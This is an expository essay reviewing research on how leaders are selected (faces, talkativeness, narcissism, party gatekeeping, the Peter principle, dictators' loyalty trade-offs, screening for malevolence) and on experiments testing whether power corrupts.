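Wanting office is evidence of unfitness only if unfit people want it more than fit people do. This was true of students in Bangalore if cheating at dice measures unfitness, but the evidence about any one student is weak. If 50% of the more dishonest half of students want a government job and 44% of the more honest half do, roughly the gap Hanna and Wang found, then learning that a student wants such a job raises the chance that he belongs to the more dishonest half from 50% to 53%. In Copenhagen, wanting to work in public service is evidence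 of honesty. Among students who virtually never cheated, 53% preferred public service, compared with about 35% of those who cheated at least half the time.

Reluctance is not a reliable sign of fitness either. Some people hold back because they have better-paid work or expect somebody else to serve, and they may well be capable. Others doubt themselves without cause or find public affairs boring. If a country preferred reluctant candidates, ambitious people would soon feign reluctance, which they could easily do by refusing a post once.

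It is more useful to know why a candidate wants office. Someone who wants to abolish child labour has as much reason to seek power as someone who wants a motorcade, and the Pakistani villages elected more of the men approached by field workers when the workers appealed to the better motive. But devotion to a cause is a doubtful reason to choose someone as a custodian. Parents who want to spare their own child a disease don't need power over other people's children. The people keenest to have that power would probably include those with the strongest opinions about which kinds of people should exist, and they could still be honest at dice, generous to charity and indifferent to pay.

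## Whom voters, parties and boards choose

Voters and company boards cannot see competence or character directly, so they rely on cues such as a face, a confident manner or a familiar name. A cue is useful only to the extent that it correlates with the trait they care about. Suppose a voter picks whichever of two ordinary candidates scores higher on a cue that correlates 0.2 with competence. If the cue and competence both follow a bell curve, she will pick the more competent candidate 56% of the time. A correlation of 0.5 would raise this to 67%, and no correlation would leave it at 50%.

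### Faces

*Inferences of Competence from Faces Predict Election Outcomes* (Todorov et al., 2005) reports experiments with photographs of candidates for the US Congress. Participants saw the winner and the runner-up side by side and said which looked more competent. The researchers discarded a participant's answer if the participant recognised either face. The candidate whom more participants judged the more competent won 71.6% of 95 Senate races and 66.8% of 600 House races. When 40 other participants saw each pair for only one second, their judgements still matched the winner in 67.6% of Senate races.

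Participants also rated the faces for other traits. Candidates who looked competent, intelligent and leaderlike tended to get more votes, but those who looked honest or likeable did not. This fits what people say they want. When Todorov asked 143 people about 13 traits, they rated competence the most important in a person seeking public office. But he knew of no good evidence that faces reveal such traits. He recalled that the captain of the *Beagle* almost refused to take Charles Darwin on the voyage because of the shape of Darwin's nose.

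These results do not mean that faces decided 70% of the races, because parties may save their most impressive candidates for the seats they can win. Atkinson, Enos and Hill (2009), in *Candidate Faces and Election Outcomes*, found that parties challenging for a seat ran candidates with better faces in closer races. After allowing for this, they estimated that a Senate challenger's face moved independent voters by about 4 percentage points and partisans by 1 to 3. Giving the challenger a different face would not have changed the winner in any of the 99 Senate elections they studied.

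The facial cues that predict election results also vary between countries. According to *Competence Judgments Based on Facial Appearance Are Better Predictors of American Elections*, looking competent predicts results far better in the United States than in South Korea. Perret, Hart and Powers (2019), in *Being a leader or being the leader*, cite research by Berggren and colleagues in which beauty explained electoral success better than apparent competence did, whereas attractiveness added almost nothing in the American races Todorov studied.

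### Talking and confidence

In small groups, people tend to treat whoever talks most as the leader. According to what psychologists call the babble hypothesis, the amount of talk matters regardless of its quality. This is hard to test because clever or outgoing people may both talk more and lead better. In *Testing the Babble Hypothesis*, MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues (2020) had 256 students in 33 groups play military or business simulations, then asked them who had led. Speaking time predicted their answers even after the researchers controlled for intelligence, personality and gender.

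LSU's *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025) describes a follow-up in which 198 students in 38 teams tried to climb a simulated Mount Everest over Zoom. The researchers assigned roles at random and gave each member information that nobody else had, such as a weather forecast, so everyone had a reason to speak. Those who spoke more again emerged as leaders. Men and women gained about equally from talking, though MacLaren had found that men received roughly one extra vote simply for being men.

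Michael Johnson, one of the researchers behind the Everest study, told LSU that speaking time is associated with intelligence but may be a better sign of dominance. A group that follows its biggest talker could therefore end up with a leader who is slightly more intelligent than its average member and much more dominant.

Overconfidence can similarly raise a person's status. In *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence*, Anderson, Brion, Moore and colleagues (2012) gave MBA students a list of historical names, events and books, some of them invented, such as "Queen Shaddock", and asked which they recognised. By the end of the term, the students who had claimed to recognise the most invented items had the highest status in their project teams. In other experiments, the researchers filmed people working together and found that overconfident people spoke more, sounded surer and seemed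 more relaxed, and that their partners took this for ability.

Big Think reports an experiment by Jessica Kennedy, Cameron Anderson and Don Moore in which people still gave overconfident group members higher status after learning that the confidence was unearned, so better information would not correct the preference for overconfident people.

Groups may accept poor ways of choosing leaders because having any leader saves time. Perret and colleagues simulated groups whose members talked until they roughly agreed. Groups with a single leader agreed faster than groups with several, because rival leaders kept winning the majority back from each other. However, in their model a group gains as much from a bad decision as from a good one, so the model explains why people want a leader but not why they should accept an incompetent one.

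### What gets people chosen and what makes them good at the job

Researchers have used meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, to compare the traits linked to becoming a leader with those linked to leading well. The figures below are corrected for errors in how questionnaires measure personality, which make correlations look smaller than they are.

*Personality and Leadership* (Judge, Bono, Ilies and colleagues, 2002) combined 73 samples that measured the "Big Five" traits, which psychologists use to describe normal personality. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) combined samples that measured narcissism. Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé combined 92 studies of psychopathic tendencies (Iowa State University, 2018).

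| Trait | Correlation with emergence | Correlation with effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Openness to experience | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Agreeableness | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Neuroticism | −0.24 | −0.22 |
| Narcissism | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Psychopathic tendencies | weakly positive | weakly negative |

All these correlations are modest. Of two people chosen at random, the more extraverted will rank higher as an emerging leader about 61% of the time. For narcissism the figure is 55%, and narcissism alone predicts which of two leaders is more effective only slightly better than chance.

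Agreeableness, which includes kindness and cooperation, is the trait closest to character in Judge's review. Agreeable people make somewhat better leaders, but groups hardly consider agreeableness when choosing a leader. This supports a milder version of the old complaint, in which groups overlook kindness rather than reject it.

The narcissism figures come from 18 samples with 3,131 people for emergence and 32 samples with 5,593 people for effectiveness. Grijalva and colleagues attribute the link between narcissism and emergence to extraversion. Narcissism correlates 0.55 with extraversion, which correlates 0.33 with emergence. Multiplying the two gives 0.18, slightly more than the observed correlation of 0.16 between narcissism and emergence. Narcissists therefore seem to become leaders because they are outgoing and assertive, and equally outgoing people without the vanity would be just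 as likely to become leaders.

Narcissists also lose some of their charm as people get to know them. The correlation between narcissism and emerging as a leader was 0.18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known them longer, though the difference could be due to chance. In an older study by Delroy Paulhus, which Grijalva and colleagues describe, members of discussion groups at first found narcissists confident and entertaining, but after several weeks called them hostile, arrogant and cold. Voters rarely get to know a candidate that well, so their view of a narcissist may be closer to the groups' first impression.

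More narcissistic leaders tended to rate themselves as more effective, but their supervisors and peers saw almost no difference. Narcissism correlated 0.29 with leaders' ratings of their own effectiveness, 0.04 with their supervisors' ratings and 0.02 with their peers'. Leaders with a moderate amount of narcissism also did better than those with very little or a lot, a pattern that doesn't show up in the near-zero overall result.

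People with psychopathic tendencies were more likely to emerge as leaders and slightly less likely to be effective, Medical News Today reports. The relationship was weak, according to a release from Iowa State University. Credé said that nothing in the results suggested that psychopaths fill every executive suite, although finding out how many executives are psychopaths would take a different kind of study. Even a correlation of 0.1 would mean that the more psychopathic of two people ranked higher on leadership emergence only 53% of the time. Landay and Harms, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, warned that organisations fail to screen out men with these tendencies, while women are penalised for the same behaviour.

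If narcissism correlated 0.16 with whatever brings one person in a thousand to high office, then by the selection formula about 7% of leaders would be more than two standard deviations above the public's average narcissism. That is three times the share in the public. But most of the emergence studies used undergraduates in brief discussions, and nobody knows whether the correlation holds for a career in politics.

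Effectiveness is also a narrow standard. Most of these studies measured it by asking supervisors, colleagues or subordinates to rate the leader, and a few used company results. A leader could score well on all of these measures while doing great harm to outsiders. The table is therefore weak evidence of how leaders would treat future generations.

### Famous names

Voters who know little about the candidates tend to prefer a name they have heard before. In *Name Recognition and Candidate Support*, Kam and Zechmeister (2013) flashed a candidate's name on a screen too briefly for participants to notice it. This made participants more likely to support that candidate, apparently because a familiar name seemed more likely to win. The effect disappeared when participants learned which candidate already held the office. Kam and Zechmeister also put up yard signs for an invented candidate before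 a county election and found that people who had driven past the signs were more likely to favour him.

Voters already know who celebrities are, while other candidates spend years and large sums becoming known. Celebrities can therefore skip the minor posts in which politicians usually prove themselves, and they depend less on a party. The actor Arnold Schwarzenegger was elected governor of California in 2003, two months after announcing that he would run, in a race with 135 candidates on the ballot.

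Celebrities' records in office vary widely. Joseph Estrada, a film star elected president of the Philippines in 1998, lost office in 2001 amid a corruption scandal, and a court later convicted him of plunder. Volodymyr Zelensky, a comedian who had played a president on television, won Ukraine's presidency in 2019 with 73% of the vote and stayed in Kyiv to lead the country when Russia invaded in 2022. Ronald Reagan, sometimes counted as a celebrity president, had already governed California for eight years. A few famous cases cannot show how celebrities perform on average, because people mostly remember the leaders who did very well or very badly.

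If success in films is unrelated to ability to govern, voters who choose by fame will do about as well as a lottery, and worse than voters who choose by a good record in a smaller office. People have also used fame to decide whose genes to pass on, and it is a similarly uninformative guide to that.

### Parties as gatekeepers

In most elections, voters can choose only among the people whom parties have put on the ballot. This screening ought to improve the choice, because party officials have often watched a candidate work for years and don't have to judge her by her looks, though they also have interests of their own.

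Mattozzi and Merlo (2015), in *Mediocracy*, explain why a party might turn away a brilliant recruit who wants to join. In their model, a party's members compete for its nomination by working for the party, and the party benefits from all their work, including the losers'. A brilliant recruit makes the others give up, so the party can lose more work from them than it gains from her.

Some invented numbers show how this works. A party has two places for recruits and will nominate whoever works harder. An ordinary recruit would give up to four months' work for the nomination, while a star, who finds the work easier, would give up to ten. If both recruits are ordinary, neither can be sure of winning, and on average they work two months each, four in total. If one is a star, the ordinary recruit does nothing 60% of the time and averages only 0.8 months. The star needs to work only two months on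 average to keep ahead of him, so the total falls to 2.8 months. The party gets more work out of two mediocre recruits. (It would do better still with two equally matched stars, if it could find them.)

The party must weigh this against the votes that a star would win. Mattozzi and Merlo find that parties are more likely to choose mediocre recruits under proportional representation than in winner-takes-all elections, because there a small advantage in talent can decide the contest.

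*Gender Quotas and the Crisis of the Mediocre Man* (Besley, Folke, Persson and Rickne, 2017) proposes that mediocre party leaders tend to surround themselves with mediocre followers. Able colleagues improve the party's chances at the next election, but one of them may replace the leader, and a mediocre leader has more to fear from them than an able one does.

The researchers tested this using data on Swedish local politicians in 290 municipalities and ten elections between 1982 and 2014. They counted politicians as more competent if their private earnings were higher than those of people of similar age, education and occupation. Competent leaders did have more competent followers. In 1993 the Social Democrats required their local parties to alternate men and women on the ballot, which forced many of them to drop men. The men became more competent in the places where the quota brought in the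 most women. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of women went with a rise of about 3 points in the share of men who were competent. If the parties had already been choosing on merit, the quota should instead have replaced good men with weaker candidates.

Much of the improvement came from mediocre male leaders resigning. The quota did not create any new talent, so this is good evidence that the parties had been passing over better people. But the study judged ability by earnings, which do not measure honesty, and a man can earn more than his peers because he is ruthless. It therefore does not show whether parties also pass over people of good character.

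### When choosers reward ability

Voters, parties and boards do get some things right. Conscientious people are among the most likely to emerge as leaders. *Intelligence and Leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) puts the correlation between intelligence and leadership at 0.27 after corrections, which is higher than the correlation for narcissism but lower than many people would expect.

Voters also punish corruption when they learn of it from a source they trust. In 2003, Brazil's government began to audit municipalities chosen by lottery and to publish the results. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) compares mayors whose audits were published before the 2004 elections with equally corrupt mayors whose audits came out afterwards. When auditors had found two violations, publication before the vote reduced a mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points,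 and the effect was larger where a local radio station could spread the news. Information from less official sources may have no effect. In coordinated experiments in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda, Dunning and colleagues (2019) found that telling voters about their politicians' performance did not, on average, change how they voted.

Company boards have better information than voters and more to lose, but they too respond to the wrong things. In *Which CEO Characteristics and Abilities Matter?*, Kaplan, Klebanov and Sorensen (2012) studied detailed assessments of candidates to run companies backed by private investors, and found that later success was more closely related to skill at getting things done than to skill with people. Yet in a larger set of assessments, described in *Are CEOs Different?*, Kaplan and Sorensen (2021) found that candidates with better interpersonal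 skills were more likely to get the job. Boards also dismiss chief executives for bad luck as well as for poor performance. According to *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (Jenter and Kanaan, 2015), a fall in an industry's performance from near the top of its range to near the bottom doubles the chance that a board will force out its chief executive.

Punishing bad leaders works best when their mistakes show up quickly. An auditor can discover within a mayor's term that public money is missing, and voters can then replace the mayor. If a custodian chose the wrong traits for a generation of children, it might take decades for anyone to notice, and by then the custodian would probably have retired. The voters judging the decision would include those children, now grown. If the custodian had made them docile, as Russell feared, they might see nothing to complain about.

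## Promotion and loyalty in firms, parties and dictatorships

Most people who reach high positions get there through a series of promotions. The superiors who decide these promotions may want to reward past work or protect their own positions, and either aim can put the wrong person in charge.

### The best seller and the best manager

The Peter principle holds that people in a hierarchy rise to their level of incompetence. An organisation promotes people who do their jobs well until they reach a job they do badly, and they stay in that job. The psychologist Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull published the principle in 1969 as a satire on office life.

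Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, tested the idea on 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms, which promoted 1,553 of them to management between 2005 and 2011. Sales are easy to count, and managing a sales team is a different job from selling. Workers who sold twice as much as their colleagues were 32% more likely to be promoted in a given month, and being the top seller on a team roughly tripled the chance.

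The researchers judged managers by how workers' sales changed when the workers moved from one manager to another, so that nobody got credit for inheriting a good team. Among the people promoted, better sellers made worse managers. If one manager had sold twice as much as another before promotion, her subordinates each sold about 6% less than the other's. In a typical team of five, the loss adds up to nearly a third of one worker's sales.

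This could be Berkson's paradox again, if firms promote weak sellers only when they have a clear talent for management. Benson and colleagues therefore compared borderline managers, who were promoted only because their firm was promoting many workers that month. If a firm cared only about management ability, it would hold everyone to the same standard, and its borderline managers should be equally good however much they had sold. But those from the bottom third of sellers did better than those from the top third, which means that firms had lowered the standard for their best sellers. Benson and colleagues estimate that promoting the workers with the most promise as managers instead would raise the average quality of management by 30%.

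Firms also seemed to overlook teamwork. Workers who shared credit for sales with more colleagues tended to become better managers, but they were less likely to be promoted than equally successful sellers who worked alone. This evidence is weaker, because the link with good management was not statistically significant among the borderline cases.

Firms may knowingly accept worse managers because the hope of promotion makes all their salespeople work harder. They relied less on sales figures when choosing managers where pay already depended strongly on performance, and where managers supervised large teams. Either way, firms promote these managers for being good at something other than managing. A government would similarly be rewarding a different skill from the one the job requires if it let a brilliant geneticist decide which traits children should have.

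### When promoting at random works

Pluchino, Rapisarda and Garofalo (2009), in *The Peter Principle Revisited*, simulated an organisation with 160 posts on six levels. Each member has a competence score between 1 and 10, with an average of 7, and leaves at the age of 60 or if the score falls below 4. The organisation fills each vacancy from the level below. The researchers tried two assumptions about what happens to competence after a promotion. In one, it stays nearly the same. In the other, which they call the Peter hypothesis, the new score is a fresh random draw that has nothing to do with the old one. The organisation's efficiency changed as follows:

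| Who wins promotion | Competence carries over | Competence is a fresh draw |
|---|---|---|
| The best | +9% | −10% |
| The worst | −5% | +12% |
| Someone at random | +2% | +1% |

Under the Peter hypothesis, promoting the best performers works badly because it moves people out of jobs they do well. Anyone promoted can expect to score 7 in the new post, so someone who scores 9 in their current job can expect to lose 2 points, and someone who scores 5 can expect to gain 2.

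Pluchino and colleagues recommend random promotion, or a random mixture of the best and the worst, to organisations that do not know which assumption holds, because neither policy causes a loss under either assumption. A follow-up, *Efficient Promotion Strategies in Hierarchical Organizations* (2011), found that making only half of promotions at random was often enough for a clear gain. Random promotion is the best choice only for people who want to avoid losses. A manager who thought the two assumptions equally likely would do best, on average, by always promoting the worst. The model supports that policy because nobody in it responds to incentives, whereas employees in a real firm would compete to perform badly in order to be promoted.

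Complete independence between performance in one job and the next is also an extreme assumption, since diligence and intelligence are likely to help in most posts. Rajguru, Churchill and Graham (2025), in *The Peter Principle Revisited*, simulated 100,000 workers with four separate skills whose importance changed from level to level. Promoting the best performers led to the largest drops in performance when the jobs differed sharply, but it worked clearly better than random promotion when skills carried over. Training people after promotion reduced the damage, and so did demoting them if their performance fell by at least 5%. Demotion is only possible, though, if somebody can remove a person who does badly.

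### Leaders who make themselves indispensable

The sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Oligarchy*, an extract from his book *Political Parties*, that organisations lose the ability to control their leaders as they grow. He had been an active member of Germany's Social Democratic Party, the first socialist party with a million members, from 1902 to 1907. The party was committed to equality, so if it could not control its leaders, others presumably could not either.

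He argues that thousands of members cannot settle every question in a meeting, so they appoint delegates. At first the members control the delegates. In the early days of the Italian farm workers' movement, a representative needed written permission, signed by every member, before he could negotiate with employers. But as the work becomes more complicated, delegates become full-time professionals who understand taxation, foreign policy and parliamentary procedure. Members with other jobs have no time to learn these things, so they cannot easily replace the delegates. Leaders can then get their way by threatening to resign. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in Italy gave up their seats after clashing with their party over a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them.

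Leaders also control who joins them. In parts of Germany, socialist leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to party congresses, and local branches often regarded members of eight or ten years as "young". When young socialists started their own movement, party and union leaders put it under a committee and gave the young four of its twelve seats. Michels concluded that organization leads to oligarchy.

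This shows that leaders are hard to remove, not that they are bad people. Michels ranked force of will first among the qualities that bring people to the top, followed by knowledge and conviction, and thought goodness of heart mattered only in exceptional cases. But he offered no measurements, and some of his examples have an innocent explanation. Italian voters, for instance, may have re-elected their deputies because they agreed with them about the strike. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) criticises him from the left but accepts that professional officials tend to take over large parties.

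Michels's "iron law of oligarchy" has exceptions. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described an American printers' union in which two organised parties competed for office and regularly defeated each other's leaders. Members could remove their leaders because a rival team was ready to take over.

### Hayek's argument about the worst

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1944), in *Why the Worst Get on Top*, a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom*, replied to people who thought that a totalitarian system might work well if decent people ran it. He argued that such a system would select against decent people. His premises are roughly these:

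1. Directing a whole society by a single plan requires a large group of people who agree about what matters.
2. Educated and intelligent people differ in their values, so the largest group that agrees will have low moral and intellectual standards.
3. A would-be dictator enlarges this group with docile and gullible people, who accept any creed they hear often enough.
4. People agree more easily on hating an enemy than on a positive programme, so he gives them an enemy.
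5. A regime that puts one goal above everything else will sometimes need cruelty and deception to reach it.
6. The leader alone sets the goal, so he needs assistants with no convictions that might interfere.
7. Decent people avoid such work, while people who enjoy power for its own sake accept it, so "the readiness to do bad things becomes a path to promotion and power".

The second premise is the weakest. Hayek gave no evidence for it, and people with high standards agree on many things, including that torture is wrong. Education also didn't prevent agreement in Germany, where nearly half of all doctors joined the Nazi party, according to the historian Michael Kater.

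The last three premises are more convincing and do not depend on the others. Any organisation that needs cruel work done will tend to promote people who are willing to do it. Hayek gave conscripting women for breeding as one example of what such a regime could seriously consider. Russell expected a breeding programme to pass from idealists to average officials. Hayek's argument implies that if the programme relied on force, its officials would be worse than average, because squeamish people would resign or fail.

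Evidence from Argentina supports the prediction. Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel (2020), in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, examined the careers of all 4,287 officers who served during the country's period of autocratic rule. Officers with poor records were more likely to join the secret police. *Autocracy's 'Loyal Losers'* (News Sources, 2026) reports that brutality there could earn them promotions, higher salaries and better pensions. Many of them seem to have joined to rescue a stalled career, and they need not have enjoyed power or cruelty.

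### Rulers who fear able subordinates

Negative selection can also happen without any dirty work. *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) models a ruler who depends on a vizier, or chief minister, who might betray him to a plotter. An able vizier is dangerous in this model because he can tell which plots will succeed.

Suppose the vizier's post is worth 10 to him, plotters offer him 15, and half of all plots would succeed with his help. If a plot fails, the ruler executes him and he gets nothing. A mediocre vizier cannot tell which plots will succeed, so he expects only 7.5 from treason, half of the 15 offered, and stays loyal. An able vizier can tell, and joins only those plots, so the ruler falls to half of all plots. Threatening a worse punishment will not deter the able vizier, because he commits treason only when the ruler will not survive to punish him. A secure ruler,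 who faces few plots, may accept this risk in return for better government, but a weak ruler will prefer a mediocre vizier.

A frightened ruler therefore counts competence against a candidate, so his ministers can be less able than the average citizen. The ruler may have needed great cunning to win power, but his successor may well be one of those ministers. Egorov and Sonin suggested in an earlier version of their paper that democracies tend to have more talented people in government partly because a dictator cannot credibly promise to spare the life of someone who plots against him and fails. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, attributes the problem to what subordinates could do elsewhere. An able official has less to lose if the ruler falls, because the next ruler will also want his services.

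One of the vizier paper's two authors called it a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), useful for a rough idea of how things work but not for precise forecasts. Real governments do not always sacrifice competence for loyalty. *Loyalty and Competence*, a study of public agencies, found highly competent officials in powerful agencies, where their loyalty matters most to the government. After one president lost office, his successor had to decide whether to keep 118 agency heads. *Loyalty or Competence* found that those with patronage ties to the old president were less likely to keep their jobs, but so were those whose agencies had performed badly. Loyalty helped loyalists only if they were acceptably competent.

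### Performance and connections in China

China's Communist Party is an important test because it has overseen enormous economic growth without facing competitive elections. Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political Turnover and Economic Performance*, found that provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995 were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts if their provinces grew faster. But Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, found no evidence that growth helped officials gain a higher rank in the Central Committee, the party's body of senior officials, at any congress since the economic reforms began. Ties to top leaders, education and success in collecting revenue did help.

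These findings may conflict partly because the party uses different standards at different levels. *Does Performance Matter?* (Landry, Lü and Duan, 2018) found that economic performance counted for more in promotions to lower posts than to higher ones. Among provincial leaders, *Political Selection in China* (Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim, 2015) found that good performance helped promotion more for those with a connection to a top politician. The researchers suggest that a connection makes an able subordinate less likely to turn on his patron, so promoting him is less risky. This fits Egorov and Sonin's model, since a ruler has a reason to avoid talent only if he doubts his subordinates' loyalty.

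On balance, the party does not seem to select against ability, but ability counts most among people its leaders already trust. Growth figures are a doubtful measure of ability because the officials who report them benefit from high numbers. Wallace (2016), in *Juking the Stats?*, found that reported provincial growth exceeded growth in electricity use by more in years when leaders changed.

Superiors also decide what counts as good performance. *State Capacity and Local Agent Control in China* (Maria Edin, 2003) describes how local officials had to meet targets for limiting births, and how missing them could cancel out success in everything else. An official could therefore count as a good performer by pressuring pregnant women, and risked his career by refusing.

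### Screening for malevolence

Selecting people for obedience is most dangerous when the leader is cruel. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that people with very dark personalities have caused some of history's worst disasters and could do permanent damage, so societies should find ways to keep them out of power. They define malevolence as very high levels of at least some of four traits: the three in the dark triad and sadism (pleasure in other people's suffering).

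Althaus and Baumann point out that malevolent people often rise to power. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Hitler had the executions of men who plotted against him in 1944 filmed and watched the film repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann see similar traits in Mao, Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot and many other dictators. They add that malevolent people "might even be overrepresented" among business, military and political leaders, because they crave power and their traits may help them get it.

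Stalin's rule ended when he died, but they argue that a dictator with an obedient artificial intelligence and some way to live indefinitely, perhaps as a copy of his brain running on a computer, might rule forever, and nobody would be able to restrain his cruelty. Even without such a dictator, malevolent leaders may be more willing than others to take reckless risks and carry out threats, which would be more dangerous as weapons and machines became more powerful.

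Althaus and Baumann therefore want tests of malevolence that candidates for the highest posts cannot cheat. They compare these tests to top-secret security clearances, which can involve interviews with former spouses and neighbours and a review of psychiatric records. Many people suspected early on that Hitler was malevolent, but his supporters could dismiss the accusation as slander. A test that everybody trusted would have shown everyone that the suspicions were correct.

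Althaus and Baumann raise serious objections to their own case. One is hindsight, because historians may look harder for sadism in rulers who killed millions than in rulers who did good. Another is that extremist ideologies have plausibly affected history much more than individual personalities have. Political instability also makes atrocities more likely, and it favours people willing to murder and betray. They reply that malevolent people are drawn to violent ideologies, and that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm. But Khrushchev and Gorbachev also governed a more settled country, and measuring how much leaders' personalities change national outcomes takes more than a few comparisons. Like Acton's list of wicked rulers, a list of tyrants cannot show that malevolent people are over-represented among rulers, because it leaves out the rulers who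 were not tyrants.

There is reason to worry about malevolent rulers even if malevolent people are not over-represented among them. *What is malevolence?*, a later essay, estimates that about 2% of the population or more have psychopathy, and gives a similar figure for narcissistic personality disorder. If 2% of people are dangerous, a group of fifty rulers drawn at random has a 64% chance of including at least one dangerous person. The essay also reports that over 16% of more than 37,000 people surveyed agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if they had to suffer too. This result suggests that milder forms of malevolence are common, although agreeing with a survey statement is far from acting on it.

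Malevolence is much harder to measure in ambitious people. Most tests are interviews or questionnaires, and a clever manipulator can give answers that make him seem kind. Former colleagues may know better, but he may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might be harder to fool, but researchers would probably have to develop them using diagnosed psychopaths, who tend to be the impulsive ones who got caught. *What is malevolence?* adds that dark traits can coexist with sincere moral convictions, so devotion to a good cause doesn't guarantee good character. It also warns against demonising people with these traits. Someone who thinks that only monsters are malevolent will be slow to suspect a colleague who is sometimes kind.

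Even a good test would wrongly flag many harmless people. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 18 dangerous people and 49 harmless ones, and miss two dangerous people. If there are plenty of good candidates, the public loses little by excluding the 49, but being publicly labelled malevolent could ruin the people excluded.

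A government could also misuse the test by branding its opponents psychopaths, as Althaus and Baumann acknowledge. *Russia's Political Hospitals* (Bloch and Reddaway, 1977) documents how Soviet psychiatrists similarly declared dissidents mentally ill and confined them. Screening is most needed when a ruthless person is close to power, but by then he may be able to decide who runs the test. Screening is safer in countries with independent courts and newspapers, but those countries already have other ways to restrain him.

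Althaus and Baumann extend their proposal to heredity. If parents come to choose among embryos by their genes, they could avoid those with the highest genetic scores for dark traits, perhaps the top 1%, which would hardly change the average person. Althaus and Baumann do not advocate genetic enhancement in general, and they think a public campaign for such selection would be premature. They fear that a regime could use it against "all forms of rebellion and independence" by calling these antisocial, which is very close to what Russell feared in 1924. If a state decided which embryos counted as malevolent, the officials who drew the line would first have to apply the standard to themselves, as Russell's physiologists would.

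## What holding power does to people

Screening candidates for good character protects the public only if those who pass stay good in office. If power itself corrupts, as Acton thought, a country must also limit what any office-holder can do.

Researchers can test whether power corrupts by assigning it at random. If a coin toss decides who becomes the boss, bosses and subordinates differ at first only by chance, so a consistent difference between them must come from the position. But participants in such experiments usually have little power and hold it only briefly.

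Researchers can also compare politicians who narrowly won an election with those who narrowly lost, a method called regression discontinuity. A candidate who wins by ten votes probably resembles one who loses by ten, so later differences between them are probably due to the result. This method tests the effects of holding real office, but only among people in close races, and some of the difference might come from losing the election rather than from holding power.

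### Experiments that hand out power

In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis had 28 business students supervise workers in a simulated company. He gave half of them formal powers, which included raising pay, cutting pay and transferring employees, according to *Replications of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*. Almost all of these students used their powers. They also thought less of their subordinates' work, credited it to their own authority and preferred to keep their distance. With only 14 students in each group, the experiment was too small to show how large such effects are.

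Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave people power over real money. In their first experiment they randomly made 162 students at a Swiss business school leaders of one or three anonymous followers in the same room. Each leader made a single decision. He could keep the default payments, give up 10 points to help his followers, or take an extra 50 points at a total cost to them of 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points and cost their followers 180. The estimated chance that a leader took one of the selfish options was:

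| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Leaders with more power were clearly more selfish, but power may not have changed their character. A leader who turns down 50 points and accepts 150 may always have been willing to act selfishly for a large enough gain. And when a leader with three followers took 50 points, each follower lost 20 points, while a lone follower would have lost 60. That may have felt less cruel, even though the total loss was the same.

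In the second experiment, 168 leaders made fifteen decisions each. Beforehand, the researchers asked all the participants which option a responsible leader would choose, and told them the result. About 81% said the default, 16% the generous option and 3% the selfish one. Every leader began with one follower and these three options. After five rounds, 72 randomly selected leaders gained two more followers, and after ten rounds they also gained a fourth, very selfish option.

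Most leaders who had rejected the selfish option as irresponsible later took it. In the last ten rounds, 47% of those whose power stayed low never took it, compared with 19% of those who gained power. Among leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% when they gained followers, then to 39% when they gained the more lucrative option. The first rise could be due to chance, so the more lucrative option may have mattered more than the extra followers. Among leaders whose power stayed low, this chance stayed between 13% and 15%.

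Weeks earlier, Bendahan and colleagues had measured the students' honesty with a questionnaire and their testosterone from saliva. Honest leaders made fewer selfish decisions at the start, but the study found no sign that honesty weakened the effect of gaining power. Testosterone seemed to strengthen that effect. The effect of power on the growth of selfish choices was more than twice as large in leaders whose testosterone was one standard deviation above average as in those one standard deviation below. But the researchers did not assign testosterone at random, so some other trait associated with it could be responsible.

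Power may also change how people see themselves. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes an experiment in which researchers told all 206 participants that they had the best leadership score, but made only half of them the boss of a group task. Being the boss made people with high testosterone more narcissistic, and this increase was linked to misusing power. Holding power may therefore have caused some of the narcissism seen in sitting leaders.

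### Loosened restraint

The most influential explanation for such results is that power loosens inhibition. Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003), in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, argued that power brings rewards and freedom, so powerful people attend to what they might gain, feel good, think quickly and act on their impulses. People without power face threats and punishment, so they look out for danger and hold back. In this theory the impulses can be good or bad, so a powerful person might be quicker both to insult a waiter and to rescue a drowning child.

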